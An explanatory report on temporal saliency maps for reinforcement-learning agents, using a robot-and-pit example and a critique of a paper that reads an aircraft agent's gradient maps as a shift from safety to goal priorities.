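# Temporal saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents: reading which inputs matter at each step of an episode

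## What a temporal saliency map measures

A temporal saliency map shows how strongly each input to a trained controller influences its output at every step of a task. Researchers make such maps for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A map may be a set of curves or bars, one for each input, or a video in which coloured patches mark the parts of the picture that matter. People usually interpret changes in the map as changes in the agent's priorities. For example, they might conclude that an obstacle mattered most while the vehicle was passing it and that the destination mattered most afterwards.

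Saliency maps were first used with image classifiers, which assign one label to each image, to mark the pixels that influenced the label. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found 54 that explain an agent's action by the importance of its inputs, 32 of which use saliency maps. Only 13 of the reviewed papers explain a sequence of actions. A temporal map falls between these two groups. It places single-step explanations side by side, but its computation doesn't link one step to the next, so the reader has to infer any connection.

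### A robot, a pit and a charging dock

As an example, suppose a robot on a floor of square tiles must reach a charging dock without falling into a pit. The dock is always in the same place, but the pit's position changes from run to run. Before each move, the robot receives an observation made up of five numbers, called features: its own two coordinates, the pit's two coordinates, and its distance to the dock. The robot then takes an action, a move of one tile in some direction, and the environment returns a reward of +10 for reaching the dock, −10 for falling into the pit, or 0 otherwise. One observation and the action that follows it make a step, and a run from the start to the dock or the pit makes an episode.

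Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines the return from step t in the standard way, as G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and the dock three moves away, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

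The policy is the trained function that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. The value V of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The value Q of an action in that state is the expected return if the robot takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the dock lies three tiles straight ahead and the pit is immediately to the right. Moving ahead has a Q of 8.1. Moving left adds two moves, so its Q is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Moving right has a Q of −10. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q moves ahead, so V is 8.1. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) also uses the difference Q − V, called the advantage of an action. Here the advantage is 0 for ahead, −1.5 for left and −18.1 for right.

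For any task of realistic size, a neural network has to estimate these values. A saliency score describes that estimate, which may be wrong about the floor.

### From a recorded episode to a map

The method for making a temporal saliency map hardly varies. A researcher freezes a trained policy, runs it for one episode, and stores the observation at every step. The researcher then chooses one of the network's outputs, such as its estimate of V, and computes an attribution for every feature in each stored observation. An attribution is a score for the feature's part in the chosen output. The map plots these scores, after rescaling, against time. For example, a map of five features over sixty steps shows 300 scores.

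Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied this method to a simulated aircraft that has to fly around a no-fly zone. They took the derivative of the highest Q-value with respect to each input, normalised the results and plotted them as bar charts. They then used the charts to draw conclusions about how the agent balances safety against efficiency. Such conclusions go well beyond the derivatives themselves, and four decisions made in producing a saliency map determine what its curves can mean.

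### Four choices that fix its meaning

The choice of output matters because a feature can affect one output strongly and another hardly at all. If the robot is one tile further back, still with the pit on its right, the Q-value of moving ahead drops from 8.1 to 7.3 and that of moving left from 6.6 to 5.9. A map of the highest Q-value would mark the distance to the dock as important, because that value falls by 0.8. But the robot still moves ahead, and the gap between ahead and left shrinks only from 1.5 to 1.4, so a map of that gap would give the distance a much smaller score.

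Wang and colleagues trained a network to play Enduro, an Atari racing game, with one part estimating state value (V) and another estimating advantages, and made a saliency map for each. On an empty road, the value map marked the road, the score display and above all the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was nearly blank. When a car was immediately in front, the advantage map lit up as well. Someone shown only the value map would think the agent's steering depended on the horizon even when steering made no practical difference.

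Some maps blend the outputs for all actions into one score, which can also mislead. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, observed that existing perturbation maps often highlight regions irrelevant to the action the agent took, and they designed a score tied to that action. Beechey and colleagues go further and distinguish between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. At one junction, both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The direction on the sign determines which way the car turns but does not affect how far it travels. An observer could use the distance on the sign to predict the length of the journey, although it does not affect the car's behaviour.

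Gradient saliency is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output would change if the feature moved very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for all features. Many maps show only its absolute value, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

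Perturbation saliency is the change in output after blurring, masking or replacing a feature or image patch. It measures the effect of a finite change to the input, but it requires running the network again for every feature, and the resulting map depends on how much is removed at a time. A Shapley value, from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed. It can therefore credit features that work only in combination, and the values add up to the difference between the output with all features revealed and the output with none.

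Gradients measure something different from the other two kinds of score, as Ancona and colleagues show with a model of two investments. The capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are therefore 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look almost ten times as important. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 500. An investor could use the gradients to decide where to add money, and the contributions to see where the existing capital came from. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about language models, uses "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for the contribution. Work on reinforcement learning mostly uses "saliency" for both.

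The gradient can also be zero where a feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1. The same could happen with the robot if the network's estimate for moving right has already bottomed out at −10 beside the pit. A small shift in the pit's position would then leave the estimate unchanged, so the gradient would give the pit no weight at the step where it rules out moving right.

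Perturbation and Shapley scores, unlike the plain gradient, require a replacement value for each removed feature, because a network with five inputs always needs five numbers. Zero is a common choice, but on the tiled floor it is a real coordinate by the wall. Beechey and colleagues note that there is no reason to expect an agent that never met a placeholder in training to treat it as a sign of missing information. There are two alternatives, and neither is right for every purpose. One is to average over values of the missing feature drawn independently of the other features. This produces impossible observations, such as a robot on the tile next to the dock with a distance reading of twelve, and the network's output on such off-distribution inputs may be arbitrary. The other is to draw only values that fit the features still known. This keeps the observations realistic, but a feature the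 network ignores can receive credit merely because it is correlated with one the network uses.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They studied a network that turns camera images, readings of a robot arm's own position and a written instruction into movements of the arm. In 30 simulated tasks, they scored each kind of input in each phase of the episode four times, replacing images with an average image, flat grey, a blurred copy and noise in turn. The rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82 for any two replacements, and the three top-ranked inputs overlapped by 86 to 93 per cent. The sizes of the scores depended on the replacement, so Kim and Park rely only on the rankings. That is a sensible rule for other maps too, though it rules out many of the conclusions people draw from the height of a curve.

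Scaling is the last choice, and the easiest to overlook. Suppose the raw scores for the robot are as follows.

| | Beside the pit | Past the pit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score of the pit's position | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Raw score of the distance to the dock | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Dock's share of the total at that step | 50% | 75% |
| Dock's score relative to the highest in the episode | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The dock's curve rises after the pit if the scores at each step are scaled to add up to 100 per cent, but falls by more than two thirds if a single scale covers the whole episode. Scaling within a step allows features to be compared at that step, but a feature's share can grow simply because the other scores shrank. Scaling across the episode keeps steps comparable, but one extreme step can flatten the rest of the plot. Gradient scores also depend on units. The gradient with respect to a distance in metres is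 a thousandth of the gradient with respect to the same distance in kilometres, and multiplying all the finished scores by a common factor does not correct this.

### Which time is on the axis

In this report, a temporal saliency map plots attributions against the steps of an episode, during which the network stays fixed and the observations change. Papers on the subject also plot attributions against other kinds of time, and often describe them in similar words.

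A single input may include past observations. The Atari agents of Wang and colleagues receive several successive frames at once, so each step yields attributions for the present frame and for earlier ones. Other networks store information about the past in an internal memory. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) shrank that memory by one per cent at each step and measured how much the policy's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. This caution applies to temporal maps in general, because a peak in one feature's curve is weak evidence about that feature if every curve peaks at the same step.

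Temporal saliency can also be measured over training, with the observations held fixed while the network changes. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) scored the same set of inputs repeatedly as agents learned, so any change in the scores had to come from the network's weights. In one task, a simulated arm parks a toy car by joystick, and attribution moved from inputs about the arm's own position to visual inputs. The paper describes a reaching phase followed by a completion phase. These are stages of training rather than stages of a single parking attempt. Early in training, the agent earned most of its reward for moving the arm towards the joystick, and only later for parking the car.

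Less commonly, saliency maps show which inputs matter to the rewards an agent expects at different future steps. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the predicted return into the reward expected at each future step, up to forty steps ahead, and makes a separate map for each from a single frame. A step can be decisive for the episode even when no single feature in it stands out. Saulières also lists methods that score whole steps instead of features, for instance to find the moments in a game of Pong that led to defeat.

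### What a reader may conclude

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that a saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong, and that no one can tell without independent knowledge of the mechanism. No one has that knowledge for a trained network. They rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program whose every byte is known, so that researchers can test attribution methods on a machine they fully understand. These tests do not show how an agent that plays on the console works. Evidence about the agent has to come from changing something and watching the result, and how much evidence is needed depends on the claim.

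The most modest claim one can make from a saliency map is that the output is sensitive to a feature at this step. A gradient establishes this by definition, for very small changes. Shapley values do not, and neither do integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible networks, such scores can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes. A feature can score zero even though the output responds strongly to it, or score positive even though the output falls as the feature rises. The paper's remedy is to query the network many times with the feature set to different values. This takes very little compute for the robot, which has only five inputs, so there is little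 reason to leave it out.

The claim that the agent's action depends on the feature is stronger. A value can change while the action stays the same, as with the robot one tile further back. Supporting the stronger claim requires changing the feature and finding that the policy picks a different action. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which compares explanation tools on agents that play the survival game Crafter, treats edits to the state as faithful evidence because the policy's own decision confirms each one. It treats SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, as useful but possibly noisy. Beylier and colleagues likewise hold that attribution profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, and they pair every profile with a test of behaviour.

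Even a changed action may have no lasting effect, since a robot knocked off its path can find its way back. To account for this, Kim and Park replaced an input during one phase and let the episode run to its end, so that every later observation came from the altered situation. They then removed the top-ranked inputs one after another and measured the loss of success. Their ranking scored 0.81, a ranking by the immediate change in the action 0.67, and a random order 0.28. With five phases and four kinds of input, scoring one task with one replacement takes nearly 2,700 runs, but the resulting map is about as reliable as temporal maps get. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, for example, the wrist camera mattered most early and the arm's readings of its own position mattered most later.

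Even so, this is not evidence that priorities changed. The arm's task stays the same, but it needs different information at different points. To say that an agent now prioritizes safety, or the goal, is the strongest claim of all, because it attributes an aim to the agent, and none of the network's inputs is an aim. The pit's coordinates represent danger only in the reader's interpretation, and they are also used to plan a route. The rewards stay fixed at −10 for the pit and +10 for the dock throughout the episode, so the pit's curve can rise and fall when the same rule is applied to a new position.

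Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, propose a form that at least makes such claims falsifiable: a concept is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the robot, the claim might be that the pit's position is salient, therefore the network has learned how close the pit is, which results in a path that avoids it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues would change the state of the environment and generate the image or numerical input from the new state, because editing pixels directly can produce a scene that the game could never show. If the claim about the robot is right, moving the pit in the simulator should shift both the saliency and the detour.

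That would confirm that the robot avoids pits. Testing its priorities also requires a conflict, such as a floor where the short route runs along the edge of the pit, with some chance of slipping, and the safe route is longer. The experimenter can lengthen the safe route until the robot stops taking it, and repeat this from positions where the pit's curve is high and positions where it is low, keeping the chance of slipping the same. If the robot accepts a longer detour where the curve is high, that supports reading the curve as a measure of priority. If it accepts the same detour everywhere, the curve has tracked the robot's position relative to the pit, while the robot's priorities have stayed the same.

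## An aircraft avoiding a no-fly zone: maps read as a shift from safety to goal

Mehmeti and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion from their map of the simulated aircraft, arguing that the agent's priority moved from safety to its destination as the aircraft left the no-fly zone behind. The task closely resembles the robot's, with one hazard, one goal and a few inputs with obvious meanings. They intend it as a first step towards a tool that would suggest routes to air traffic controllers.

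### The grid, the rewards and the network

The airspace is a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles. The aircraft starts at the top centre, at (20, 39), and its target is the bottom centre, at (20, 0). A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles lies between them, centred at (20, 20). As the authors describe the environment, these positions are fixed and only the initial heading changes between episodes. The simulator draws it at random between 225° and 315°, presumably up to 45° either side of a course straight down the grid. At each step the agent turns the aircraft 5° left, turns it 5° right or keeps the heading. An episode ends when the aircraft leaves the grid near the target, enters the zone, touches another edge or flies for more than 700 steps.

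The agent earns nothing for a step that brings the aircraft closer to the target and loses 2 points for a step that takes it further away. It loses 200 points for entering the zone and 50 for touching the boundary. The printed table gives both of these penalties the same description, evidently a copying error. Leaving the grid at exactly x = 20 earns 200 points. The reward shrinks as the exit point moves sideways, to 90 at six nautical miles from the target and almost nothing at the corners.

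These rewards create little conflict between safety and efficiency. The authors want the aircraft to keep its distance from the zone, but no reward depends on that distance, so skimming the edge carries no penalty. The shortest route around the zone is also only about 40.3 nautical miles long, compared with 39 for the straight line through it. An aircraft on that route gets closer to the target at every step, so it incurs no penalties and receives its 200 points at the exit. Because the agent never has to give up much of one aim for the other, its priorities are hard to test.

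The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. It has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The authors' definition of the state also lists the zone's radius, which would make seven. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each and three outputs, one for each action. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network has fewer than 18,000 adjustable numbers.

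During training, the program stores every step the agent takes and learns from random samples of these steps, because consecutive steps of a flight are too alike to be useful in order. For each sampled step, it compares the network's estimate Q(s, a) with a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies that last value so that the target doesn't shift with every adjustment. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target. To explore, the agent sometimes takes a random action, less often as training goes on.

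### Three phases of one flight

At each step, the map shows the normalised gradient of the highest Q-value, ∂Q_max/∂s, with one score for each of the six inputs. The published charts cover one sample episode, which lasted 315 steps and ended at the target. The authors divide the episode into three phases.

| Steps | Scores | The authors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | The zone's coordinates have high scores, the distance to the target gains weight, and the aircraft's own coordinates have moderate scores | The agent balances avoiding the zone against making progress |
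| 150–200 | The zone's coordinates reach their peak, and the distance to the target begins a steady rise | Safety dominates the agent's decisions, and the goal starts to take over as the threat recedes |
| 200–315 | The distance to the target dominates, the zone's coordinates fall away, and the aircraft's x-coordinate gains weight | The agent concentrates on the target and makes small sideways corrections |

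Mehmeti and colleagues conclude from this sequence that the agent adapts its priorities to the situation. They even take the final pattern as a sign that the agent is confident of its course.

The paper's account isn't entirely consistent. Steps 140 to 150 belong to no phase. The target's score is already growing in the early phase, yet the paper says it "begins to rise" in the next one. The paper also describes the early phase as a transition from safety to goal-directed flight, although the zone's scores peak only afterwards. The timing of the shift therefore depends on whether it is marked by the rise in the target's score or the peak in the zone's scores.

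### The case for their reading

Still, this reading is consistent with the flight path. The agent cannot change the aircraft's speed, so on a roughly symmetrical path the aircraft would draw level with the centre of the zone at about step 155 and with its lower edge at about step 195. The zone's scores therefore peak while the aircraft is alongside it and fall once it is clear. The growing weight of the x-coordinate near the end also makes sense, because the reward for leaving the grid depends only on that coordinate. This agreement is some evidence in the network's favour, since a peak in the zone's scores at step 300 would have been a reason to distrust it.

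The map is also easy to read because each of the six scores belongs to a named input. With an Atari agent, someone has to decide which object a bright patch belongs to. The gradients of such a small network take so little computation that a controller's display could show the map in real time.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also wants machine-learning systems to be explainable. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It lists four groups who need this information: developers, certifiers, users such as pilots and controllers, and people who analyse the system's behaviour afterwards, such as accident investigators. Pilots and controllers need explanations that help them trust the system, anticipate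 its behaviour and understand its decisions. The other groups need much more detail about its inner workings. The paper includes saliency maps among the methods for explaining a single output, but only as an illustration and mainly for networks that process images.

EASA expects explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators to help establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, and it considers explanation impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance. A gradient meets that standard only for very small changes in an input. It does not support a claim about the agent's priorities, which a controller would be most likely to remember. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) warned that operators may trust a system's outputs too much as well as too little. A saliency map that resembles a sensible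 pilot's attention could easily encourage too much trust.

The 2024 concept paper left reinforcement learning for a later edition. EASA (2026) released a draft of that edition in June and invited comments until 12 August. Binding rules will take longer. The agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and as of September 2026 had not responded to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

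### What the paper leaves out

Mehmeti and colleagues call their saliency map a preliminary approach, their training run a preliminary experiment and their grid a simplified testbed. They plan to split the reward into parts, visualise the policy and add counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have made the agent act differently. The paper describes some unfinished work as if it were done. The introduction mentions control of the aircraft's speed, although the agent only steers, and the results section announces an analysis of the reward's parts that doesn't follow. The manuscript the authors released in July 2026 is the version accepted for the 2025 conference, so it doesn't contain the planned additions.

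They also hope to move to more realistic traffic, for which simulators exist. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the British research programme Project Bluebird, describes an agent trained on a digital model of London's area control centre that includes data from more than 20 million flights.

The paper describes the work as preliminary, but its conclusions are much bolder than that, and the evidence for them is thin. It charts one flight and does not state how many others the authors examined or how often the trained agent reaches the target. Without a success rate, readers can't tell whether the flight is typical. Since only the initial heading varies, 91 flights would cover every whole degree of it, and mapping them all would take very little computation. The authors could then have checked whether the three phases appear in every successful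 flight, and what the map looks like when the aircraft strays into the zone.

Other omissions make the charts hard to interpret or reproduce. The authors do not give the discount factor, the rule they used to normalise the gradients, or the way they scaled the inputs. The heading is in degrees and the other five inputs are in nautical miles, so the relative heights of the bars may partly reflect the choice of units. The authors did not compare the gradients with a second attribution method. They report no intervention, such as moving the zone and flying again to see whether the path and the scores change as their interpretation implies. They also report no test with controllers, although they present the maps as a way to build controllers' trust.

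The European research project JARVIS, which helped fund the paper, has tested an assistant that helps air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a validation session in March 2025 at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. That assistant uses historical data to imitate human reasoning, according to ENAC's project page, *JARVIS*, whereas the agent on the grid learned by trial and error. Because the two systems are different, the session is not evidence for or against the saliency maps.

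### Similar claims about drones and other aircraft

Other aviation researchers have drawn similar conclusions from better-documented maps. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Nabil and Song (2020) trained a simulated drone to fly to a goal 70 metres away among large stones. Its inputs are a depth image and six numbers describing its motion and its position relative to the goal. Unlike the aircraft, the drone loses reward for coming within five metres of an obstacle, so keeping clear is part of its training objective. They approximated Shapley values for each of the drone's three commands: forward speed, climb and turning.

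In one flight, they attributed a right turn at step 0 to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, and turns at steps 53 and 89 to features of the depth image, such as the edge of a stone. The goal matters first and the obstacle later, the reverse of the order on the aircraft's map. The drone starts facing away from its goal and meets the stone on the way, so the order may reflect only the layout of the flight.

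He and colleagues also state the reference input behind their scores, a drone that has just taken off with no obstacle in view. Stating it makes the explanations more precise, but they are still easy to misread. For example, they describe the action at step 0 partly as "slow down", although the drone has barely begun to move. The phrase means only that the network outputs a lower speed than the 3.71 metres per second it would output for the reference input. To find general patterns, they pooled the scores from 20 flights (2,858 steps) and found that the angle to the goal was the most important input for turning. The drone reached its goal about 75 per cent of the time. They concede that some explanations don't make sense.

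*Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning* (Guo, Zhou and Wei, 2022) studies agents that keep aircraft apart on crossing routes. Every 12 seconds, each agent tells its aircraft to accelerate, decelerate or hold its speed. To make saliency maps for certifiers, the authors varied the positions and speeds of the aircraft around a recorded state 1,000 times and fitted a linear approximation to the changes in the policy's output. They avoided many impossible inputs by keeping every aircraft on its route and not letting the varied positions cross an intersection.

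The maps score each feature separately for each action, and the sign of the score shows whether the feature makes that action more or less likely. For an aircraft flying between two others on the same route, the position of the one behind had more influence on accelerating, and the position of the one ahead had more influence on decelerating. A second group of three aircraft gave the same result. An experimenter could check which neighbour affects which action by moving one aircraft in the simulator.

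For pilots and controllers, Guo and colleagues trained a small decision tree to imitate the network. Their reading of the tree comes closer to a claim about priorities. The first branch of one tree gives most weight to the aircraft's distance from its destination, which they find sensible because the destination is the aircraft's ultimate goal. But the tree is a separate model. They tested how often it chose the same action as the network, and two models can choose the same action while weighing the inputs differently.

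Designers can also separate the aims within the agent itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, split the Q-value into a safety part and an efficiency part. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, combined specialised components with explicit rules that choose between them, so a display can show whether the agent is following its route or evading another aircraft. Users don't have to infer this priority from a curve, because the rule that selects the component is part of the agent.

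Hamm also tested explanations, including saliency maps based on Shapley values, with 26 people from industry and research. Their understanding improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task, and their trust in the agent's decisions rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) examined how expertise affects people's workload, their acceptance of such explanations and their intention to use them. Studies like these could show whether the aircraft's maps would help a controller, but not whether the agent's priorities had changed. Greater trust would be a benefit only if the explanation were correct.

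## What else could make the aircraft's curves rise

The inputs, output and scaling that Mehmeti and colleagues chose could make the curves on the aircraft's map rise and fall in the published order, first the zone's and then the target's, even if the agent's priorities never changed. The derivations and worked examples below are this report's own analysis unless the text cites a source. They use simple formulas in place of the trained network, so they can identify possible causes but can't establish which of them affected the curves in the published flight.

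### An input that never changes

As the paper describes the task, the centre of the no-fly zone is at (20, 20) in every episode, so two of the network's six inputs are constants. This limits what the network can learn from them. Each unit in the first hidden layer adds a number of its own, called its bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, changes each weight and bias in proportion to its effect on the error. If δ is the derivative of the error with respect to z, the chain rule gives a derivative of δ for the bias and δxᵢ for the weight on input i. When xᵢ always equals the same constant c, the weight's derivative is c times the bias's derivative at every training step, and therefore:

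change in wᵢ = c × change in b

The weight learns only what the bias also learns. The network can still learn to avoid the zone, because certain values of the aircraft's coordinates lead to a penalty. But it never learns what would happen if the zone were somewhere else, which is what the gradient with respect to the zone's coordinates should describe.

The two zone coordinates are both 20, so if they have the same scale, their weights receive identical updates. Any difference between their curves must come from the random weights the network had before training. Suppose the program divides all coordinates by 40, which makes both inputs 0.5, and one unit starts with weights of 0.10 and −0.05 on them. If training raises the unit's bias by 0.2, it also raises both weights by 0.1, to 0.20 and 0.05. The unit is then four times as sensitive to the zone's x-coordinate as to its y-coordinate, by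 chance. If the program uses the raw value of 20 instead, training that raises the bias by the same amount raises both weights by 4, to 4.10 and 3.95, and the two curves would look almost the same.

Even the choice of origin matters. If the programmer measures coordinates from the centre of the grid, both zone inputs are 0 and their weights never change, so every zone score is a mixture of the random numbers those weights started with. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found that adding a constant to the inputs can change the maps of many saliency methods even when it has no effect on the model. Such a shift doesn't change the plain gradient of a trained network, but here the shift comes before training and changes the weights themselves.

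A constant input can still have a curve that rises and falls. Its gradient is the sum of its weights on all the hidden units, each multiplied by that unit's current effect on the highest Q-value. Those effects change during the flight, as the aircraft's position and heading switch units on and off or a different action becomes the best one. The curve may peak beside the zone because the estimated values change steeply there and the active units have large effects on the output. But this would tend to raise the scores of all inputs, including any that carry no information.

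The argument holds only if the zone stayed in one place throughout training, as the paper implies it did. The factor c also depends on the training rule, which the paper doesn't name. *Adam* (2014) introduced a widely used rule that adjusts each step for the usual size of the gradient. Under this rule, multiplying all of a weight's gradients by c leaves its steps unchanged, so the weight moves as far as the bias instead of c times as far. The zone's two weights still receive identical updates and contain no information about a moving zone.

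*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a related theorem for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that never vary in certain directions. The weights in those directions keep their random starting values, which can make the network very sensitive to changes absent from its training data. The guarantee is weak when there are few such directions. With two, as for the aircraft, the theorem guarantees a large gradient with a probability of only about 12 per cent. It therefore supports the mechanism but does not show how strong the effect was.

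Melamed and colleagues also show that using smaller starting weights or penalizing large weights reduces the problem. For the aircraft, penalizing all weights and biases would gradually erase the random differences between the zone's two curves. The curves would then coincide but still not show what happens when the zone moves.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, demonstrate how much freedom training leaves. They prove that for any classifier there is another that gives the same answers on all realistic data but has almost any gradient map one could wish for. The aircraft makes this easy to see. Add the following term to every Q-value:

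k(x, y) × (zone's x-coordinate − 20)

The term is zero in every training episode, so it doesn't change the estimates or the flight. But it adds k(x, y) to the gradient for the zone's x-coordinate, and k can be any function, including one that peaks when the aircraft is beside the zone. Anders and colleagues deliberately produced image classifiers whose saliency maps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. Nobody manipulated the aircraft's network, but ordinary training leaves the choice of k to chance.

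### Two inputs with the same information

The distance to the target adds no information to the aircraft's coordinates, because it follows from them:

d = √((x − 20)² + y²)

On the centre line, where x = 20, the distance equals y. A network can therefore base its estimate on either input or a mixture of the two. The table shows three possible estimates for an aircraft at (20, 10). A real value would fall with distance, but the sign makes no difference here.

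| Estimate | Result | Gradient for distance | Gradient for y | Distance's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q = d | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Q = y | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Q = 5d − 4y | 10 | 5 | −4 | 56% |

All three give the same answer, but one map would show an agent concentrating on its target and another would show an agent ignoring the distance. The estimates differ more when the aircraft is off the centre line. Beside the zone, at (25, 20), they are 20.6, 20 and 23.1, so training can separate them to some extent. At (21, 10), on the way to the exit, they are 10.05, 10 and 10.25. They are therefore harder to tell apart in the final phase, where the paper treats the dominance of the distance as a sign that the agent is concentrating on its target.

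Training does determine how the value changes when the aircraft moves. Near the centre line, reducing y by one mile also reduces the distance by about one mile, so the two gradients should be added. The sums are 1 + 0, 0 + 1 and 5 − 4, all equal to 1. The chain rule is enough to make this correction for the aircraft. Anders and colleagues propose a general version, which keeps only the part of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. Estimating those directions for one set of photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

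The corrected map would have only three curves, for x, y and heading. The zone's coordinates would disappear because they never vary, and the distance would merge with x and y. Without separate curves for safety and the goal, the map could not show one taking over from the other.

Good flying would not make the original map more reliable. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt and Upadhyay (2022) argue that attributions are meaningful only if they align with the directions in which the data vary. They also show that a model can predict accurately on new data without this alignment.

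Perturbation doesn't remove the ambiguity. Setting the distance to 30 while leaving the aircraft at (20, 10) creates an impossible input, like the robot's false distance reading, and the three estimates become 30, 10 and 110. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) both warn that such replacements make importance scores unreliable when inputs are correlated.

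A Shapley calculation would, however, be informative for the constant inputs. If the replacement values came from the training flights, every replacement for 20 would be 20, so the zone's coordinates would score zero at every step. Comparing that map with the published one would show that the zone's peak depended on the method.

### Inputs that help to interpret others

An input can also earn a high score by making another input easier to use. Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it has no association with the predicted quantity but still improves the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Disease risk may depend on blood pressure and not on age. But normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model needs the patient's age to use the reading correctly.

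*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem to two inputs, one containing the signal plus noise and the other only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1. A gradient map gives both inputs the same importance, although the second alone predicts no better than chance.

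They then let the noise in the two inputs be only partly correlated. In the best linear model, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −cs₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With their variances of 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the two weights almost equal in size.

Most of the methods they examined, including integrated gradients and the usual versions of SHAP, give some importance to the suppressor. One exception, which applies to linear models, scores each input by its covariance with the output. It gives the suppressor a score of zero, and would do the same for the aircraft's constant inputs.

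Other papers look for remedies in the data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that importance scores need knowledge of how the inputs cause one another. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether removing correlations between inputs before training improves explanations. Whitening also rescales every input to the same variance, which is impossible for an input that never varies.

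Haufe and colleagues conclude that such scores can't show whether a model relies on sensible evidence. That conclusion needs qualifying, because the gradient correctly shows that these models use the second input. The mistake is assuming that an important input must itself be a sign of the thing predicted.

The same mistake would be possible with the aircraft if the zone moved between episodes. Danger would then depend on the aircraft's position relative to the zone, which the network would have to compute by subtracting one coordinate from the other. A high score for the zone's position would show that the network was computing this relative position, which is necessary for safety but also for planning an efficient route.

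### A value that rises without affecting the choice

The gradient of the highest Q-value can be large for an input that doesn't change the action, as with the robot's distance to the dock. Suppose two of the aircraft's actions have the values Q₁ = 10 + d and Q₂ = 9 + d, where d is a distance. The gradient of Q₁ with respect to d is 1, so d looks important, even though the first action is better by 1 at every distance.

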